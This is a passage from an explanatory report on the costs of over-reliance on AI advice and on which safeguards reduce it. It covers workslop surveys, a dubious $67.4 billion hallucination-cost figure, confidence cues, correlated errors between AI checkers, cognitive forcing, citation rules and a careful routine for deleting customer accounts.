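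The wording may also surprise companies. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filling Trends for 2026* reports that insurance specialists warn the definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys.

Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay for business interruptions involving AI. National Law Review mentions dedicated AI insurance policies from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's.

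An insurance exclusion does not cancel a professional's liability to a client. The professional must pay excluded claims from their own funds, which gives them a stronger reason to check AI output but may leave the client with less compensation.

### Rework and "workslop"

Companies incur smaller losses when someone passes on poor AI output and a colleague has to fix it. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call this output "workslop", which they define as work that looks polished but has little substance (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025). It may be vague or incomplete without being false, so it only partly overlaps with over-reliance.

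BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, surveyed online in August and September 2025, had received AI-generated workslop in the past month. The Decoder's *AI-generated workslop is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated, on average, that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. Coworkers sent 40% of it, staff sent 18% to their managers, and managers sent 16% to their staff.

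Respondents spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 workers. These two figures match only if the $186 applies to the employees who receive workslop, not to everyone:

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million

If every employee cost the company $186 a month, the total would be $22.3 million.

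Even the lower total is a gross cost. BetterUp reports that each instance took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. That is 18% of the 111 minutes. Scaling the costs down to match gives about $34 a month for each affected employee and $1.6 million a year for the company. It is unclear whether the 20 minutes already accounts for the time the sender saved. If it does not, the net cost could be smaller, or the company could come out ahead.

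The survey relied on people's memories and on their guesses about whether a colleague had used AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it presents its services as a way to deal with the problem.

### Where the $67.4 billion figure comes from

Many websites state that AI hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, attributes the number to a 2025 report by the website AllAboutAI. His essay argues that companies need automated fact-checking. It calls the amount "documented losses" but contains no sample, list of losses or calculation.

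The attribution of the $67.4 billion figure changed as others repeated it. Four Dots also credits AllAboutAI, but UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026) credits an analysis by Suprmind. DesignRush uses the figure in a headline, *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight*, and ViviScape adds a projection of $112 billion for 2025. Readers who see the number credited to several sources may mistake this for independent confirmation. The figure has no known method behind it, so it should be given no weight as an estimate.

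It also fits badly with another popular figure. UD's description of the $67.4 billion includes lost reputation, legal disputes and the time employees spend checking output. ViviScape puts checking time alone at 4.3 hours a week for the average business user, or about $14,200 a year. At that rate, fewer than 5 million employees would account for the whole $67.4 billion:

$67.4 billion ÷ $14,200 ≈ 4.7 million

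This would leave nothing for lawsuits or bad decisions. Leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, and probably far more than 5 million of them use AI at work, so the two figures can hardly both be right. The origin of the $14,200 figure is also uncertain, because Spivack attributes it to Forrester Research, while UD attributes it to research cited by the National Law Review.

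A survey by the consulting firm EY has a clearer source but measures something broader, financial losses from AI-related risks. EY (2025) questioned 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Almost all (99%) reported such losses, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million, which is less than 0.5% of revenue for companies of this size.

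Cybersecurity Dive reports EY's total as $4.3 billion. This is roughly the average loss multiplied by the number of respondents, so it covers only the surveyed companies. The most common risks were breaking AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased output. These figures don't show how much of the total came from people acting on wrong advice.

### Gross and net cost

To find out whether an AI tool costs more than it saves, a company would have to measure both sides:

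net benefit = time saved + errors avoided − checking − rework − losses from accepted errors

The $14,200 figure covers only the time spent checking, at about $64 an hour for 4.3 hours a week, and does not subtract the time AI saves. If an employee saves six hours a week by drafting with AI and spends 4.3 of them checking the drafts, the net gain is 1.7 hours a week, worth about $5,600 a year. The gross figures would still count that employee as a cost of $14,200. A single undetected mistake as expensive as Wu's, at $22,200, would cancel about four years of the gain.

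Few sources measure costs and benefits in comparable terms. In EY's survey, 79% of executives reported gains in efficiency and productivity and 48% reported cost savings, but EY's announcement gives no dollar value for these benefits to compare with the average loss of $4.4 million. The experiment with Copilot measured the time developers saved but not what their insecure code would cost in use. The Swedish breast-screening trial came closer, because it compared cancers found, false alarms and radiologists' workload in the same randomly assigned groups.

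AI use can have a net benefit overall and still cause one person a large loss. If a law firm saves hundreds of hours with AI but loses one client's case because of an invented citation, the firm may still gain far more than it loses. The client bears the loss unless the firm or its insurer pays compensation.

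## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance?

A good safeguard makes people accept less wrong advice without making them reject more right advice. Both effects matter because advice is usually right. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, the professional followed 75 pieces of right advice and 12 pieces of wrong advice. A warning that made this person reject a random tenth of the advice they had followed would prevent about one error and cause seven or eight. Many studies report only one of the two effects, or a single score that combines them.

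### A traffic light for doctors

In a trial published in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested two cues on 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the two cues, which were a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice with a red, orange or green light.

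Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had seen the cues. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues helped doctors who were already trained, which is encouraging because training had not fully protected doctors from flawed advice in the same team's earlier trial.

The overall score covers all six cases, so it does not show whether the doctors treated right advice differently from wrong advice. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The cues may also have made doctors doubt some good advice, though any such loss was smaller than the gain. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked.

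According to the trial's registry entry, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the light depends on the average rating. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if the average is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. The table shows invented ratings for wrong advice, assuming ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 80%.

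| What the three models make of the error | Ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have doubts | 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% | Red |
| One has doubts | 100%, 100%, 50% | 83% | Orange |
| None notices | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | Orange |
| None notices, and all are certain | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Qazi and colleagues average the scores of three models so that one badly calibrated model does less damage, but this also means two wrong models can outweigh the one that is right. In the second row, the doubtful model's score would have to fall below 40% to turn the light red. If all three models miss the error, the doctor sees a reassuring light for wrong advice.

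GPT-5.1 also wrote the original advice, so it was partly rating its own work. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves and GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to make them. In ordinary use, the errors would be its own, and it would be more likely to rate them highly.

### Why a second AI is a weak check

If three AI checkers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single checker.

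When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that they make different mistakes. In the same paper, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the checkers may not become more independent as AI improves.

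Asking one model the same question several times reduces random errors, but not errors the model makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much AI verdicts vary by chance. Of 100 comparisons, about 14 can be expected to come out wrong because of this variation if the model judges each one once, and about 5 if it judges each one 11 times and the majority decides. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took five votes from a small model instead of one, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

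A checking model that reads the first model's answer can also be swayed by it. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer if it already leans towards the same mistake. A second model is therefore least likely to correct the errors it shares with the first.

Errors that the AI and the checker share reduce *d*, the chance that a check finds an error, in the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong. An independent check that catches 80% of the errors leaves 1% of answers wrong. If the checker shares half of the errors, misses all of those and catches 80% of the rest, 3% of answers remain wrong.

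Looking up a case in a legal database is a much stronger check because the database does not rely on a model to determine which cases exist. A database can still include an invented case, though. After Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text, according to UNC Law Library, but they removed it and added disclaimers within days.

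A check by a second AI model is still useful as a quick first pass, and any warning it gives is a good reason to look at the source. It is risky to skip the source just because the model gave no warning.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some safeguards, called cognitive forcing functions, change when or how people see AI advice so that they have to think before accepting it. The simplest makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

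*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three safeguards in a meal-planning task with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of the three safeguards, which required them to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

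The table shows how well they identified the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On this measure, forcing reduced over-reliance. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, the fall from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people using it with forcing still did much worse than people without AI.

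Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that accuracy on those questions was roughly 72% when people saw the advice immediately and 67% with forcing. The experiment did not test this difference directly, and it could be due to chance, but if real it would cancel most of the benefit of forcing.

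In the 2021 experiment, people found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust or like them significantly less. Later papers, such as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), often say that users dislike the most effective forcing methods, which is a stronger claim than these ratings support. People in the experiment who liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chooses the most popular design may choose a less safe one.

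Newer tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before the final review, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

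People who examined the assumptions over-relied least, and those who answered the "what if" questions over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that the type of question affects over-reliance, but it doesn't show that asking questions is better than asking none. Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though people who answered them over-relied more.

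Another method leaves part of the explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that such partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). In both tasks, people can check the answer on the screen. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three cognitive forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 participants in a harder setting, psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. The methods worked especially poorly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give to LLMs, mentions work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse.

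Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also anchor people to their own mistakes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, discusses earlier experiments in which people under time pressure tended to stick with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. The paper suggests that showing the advice first may give a better balance of speed and accuracy in an emergency.

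### Expressions of uncertainty

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's".

Such phrases help only if the model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Training can work against this. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models learn from human ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. A model that hedged every answer would be no better, because people would reject its correct answers too.

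More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily more useful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was less sure of.

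Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them search the web less and open fewer of the links provided, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o-mini, and a model with better-calibrated confidence might have produced better results.

General warnings are simpler. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical tasks in which warning people about AI errors reduced how far they adopted the AI's bias. Warnings have to be prominent, because users can miss small print, as Wu, the sesame farmer, did with the notice above his spraying plan. Even a prominent general warning doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

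### Links to sources

Links to sources let people check an answer, but can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with doctors correcting 110 wrong answers but changing 23 right answers to wrong ones.

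Chanda and colleagues measured both halves of good reliance, and the results depended on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported the AI:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Wrong at first: adopted the AI's right answer | Right at first: resisted the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

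The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors found a source that seemed to support its answer, and on 65.8% of the others, so apparent support was a useful clue to whether the AI was right. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

The numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. The study also had no group that saw the answers without links, so it can't show whether the links reduced over-reliance. Earlier research on LLM explanations, described above, found that links did reduce reliance on wrong answers. The practical lesson is to read the cited passage and check whether it supports the exact claim.

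### Training and habits

Training has a weaker record than its popularity suggests, as the earlier trial of doctors trained in AI use showed. It may work better if it teaches the habits of the careful chatbot users described earlier, such as reading the task first, but nobody has yet shown that teaching these habits reduces errors.

Liu and colleagues suggest building software that intervenes only when it detects risky behaviour, such as pasting whole paragraphs without editing them. This could spare careful users extra work and lead to fewer needless rejections of correct advice. This is still a proposal, and the software would need to distinguish careless copying from sensible copying of a correct answer.

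### Rules for filings and reviews

Courts and employers mostly rely on rules, which are based more on judgment than on experiments. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. The library links the change to the burden on court staff, who otherwise have to find false citations.

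In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. The court decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Lawyers there still have to check their citations, and even without the rule, the court fined one of them in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

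There is no good evidence on whether certification reduces false citations. Signing a certificate might remind lawyers to check their citations and make it harder to excuse not checking, but lawyers who sign briefs without reading the cases can also sign a certificate without checking. Counts of published cases would not settle the question, because a new rule may also make judges look harder for false citations. A better test would compare random samples of filings from before and after Florida's rule change with filings from a state without such a rule.

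The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 sensibly calls for the most verification where an undetected error would do the most harm. But it is guidance on lawyers' duties, not a tested procedure, and lawyers must still judge how much checking is enough. For citations in a court filing, enough checking means opening every case and reading the cited passage. This exposes invented cases and quotations, and usually misdescribed rulings too. Nobody has measured how many lawyers do this when a deadline is close.

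Amazon reportedly now requires a second reviewer for some changes. A second reviewer adds protection only by checking the work separately, which the second lawyers in *Mata* and *Couvrette* did not do. A law firm could ensure a separate check by having the reviewer look up the cases independently and record which passages they read, instead of asking them to approve the finished brief.

### When a person in the loop cannot help

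Many organisations promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what the AI produces. That person needs the authority to reject the output, enough time to check it, and information that does not come from the AI.

A reviewer who has to approve 40 recommendations an hour has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 12 an hour and has to approve the other 28 unchecked. A doctor writing in Psychiatric Times (2026) describes a nurse whose oversight was only nominal because she swiped away an alert dashboard without looking at it. She had four deteriorating patients and a fifth refusing medication. Health Education England's guidance on clinical decisions, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, lists time pressure and a lack of confidence as possible reasons why clinicians accept AI output uncritically.

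More time does not help a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary or the outdated wiki page that misled the AI. Joel MacMull had the time and information to find the false citations in *Flycatcher*, but he could not withdraw another lawyer's brief himself. Similarly, an employee may find an error but need a manager's permission to delay a launch.

### A routine for deleting customer accounts

Checking AI advice is worth more when a mistake would be harder to undo. In an invented example, an engineer asks an AI system to write a command that deletes inactive customer accounts from a company's live database. The command has a 2% chance of selecting the wrong accounts, and a check would find 80% of such errors. If the company could restore the accounts easily, a mistake would cost $2,000, and the check would be worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $32. If the deletion were permanent, a mistake would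 cost $200,000, and the same check would be worth $3,200.

The engineer should therefore spend little time checking the AI's comments and layout, make the first change reversible, and save the most thorough checks for the permanent deletion:

1. **Write down the expected result before asking the AI.** The engineer defines an inactive account as one with no login for three years and no unpaid balance. A separate business report suggests that there are about 12,000.
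2. **Check the AI's assumptions against the live system.** The command uses a field called "last login". The engineer asks the team that runs the database whether this includes logins from the phone app. If it does not, the command would delete active customers.
3. **List the accounts without changing them.** If the command finds 31,000 instead of about 12,000, the engineer stops and finds out why.
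4. **Look for both common and rare errors.** If 5% of the selected accounts are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is about 6%. The engineer therefore also searches the whole list for accounts with a recent payment or an unpaid balance, which should return nothing.
5. **Make the first change reversible.** The engineer backs up the database, tests that the backup can be restored, and disables the accounts for 30 days instead of deleting them. A first batch of 100 limits the damage if something still goes wrong.
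6. **Get a second person to check before the permanent deletion.** This colleague knows the database, has time set aside and can cancel the job. They write their own query from the definition in step 1, without seeing the AI's version, and compare the two lists.
7. **Delete only the accounts that are still inactive.** After 30 days, the engineer removes from the list any customer who has tried to log in or complained, and repeats the search for payments and balances. The colleague then approves the exact command that will run, and any later edit to it, including one by the AI, needs a new approval.
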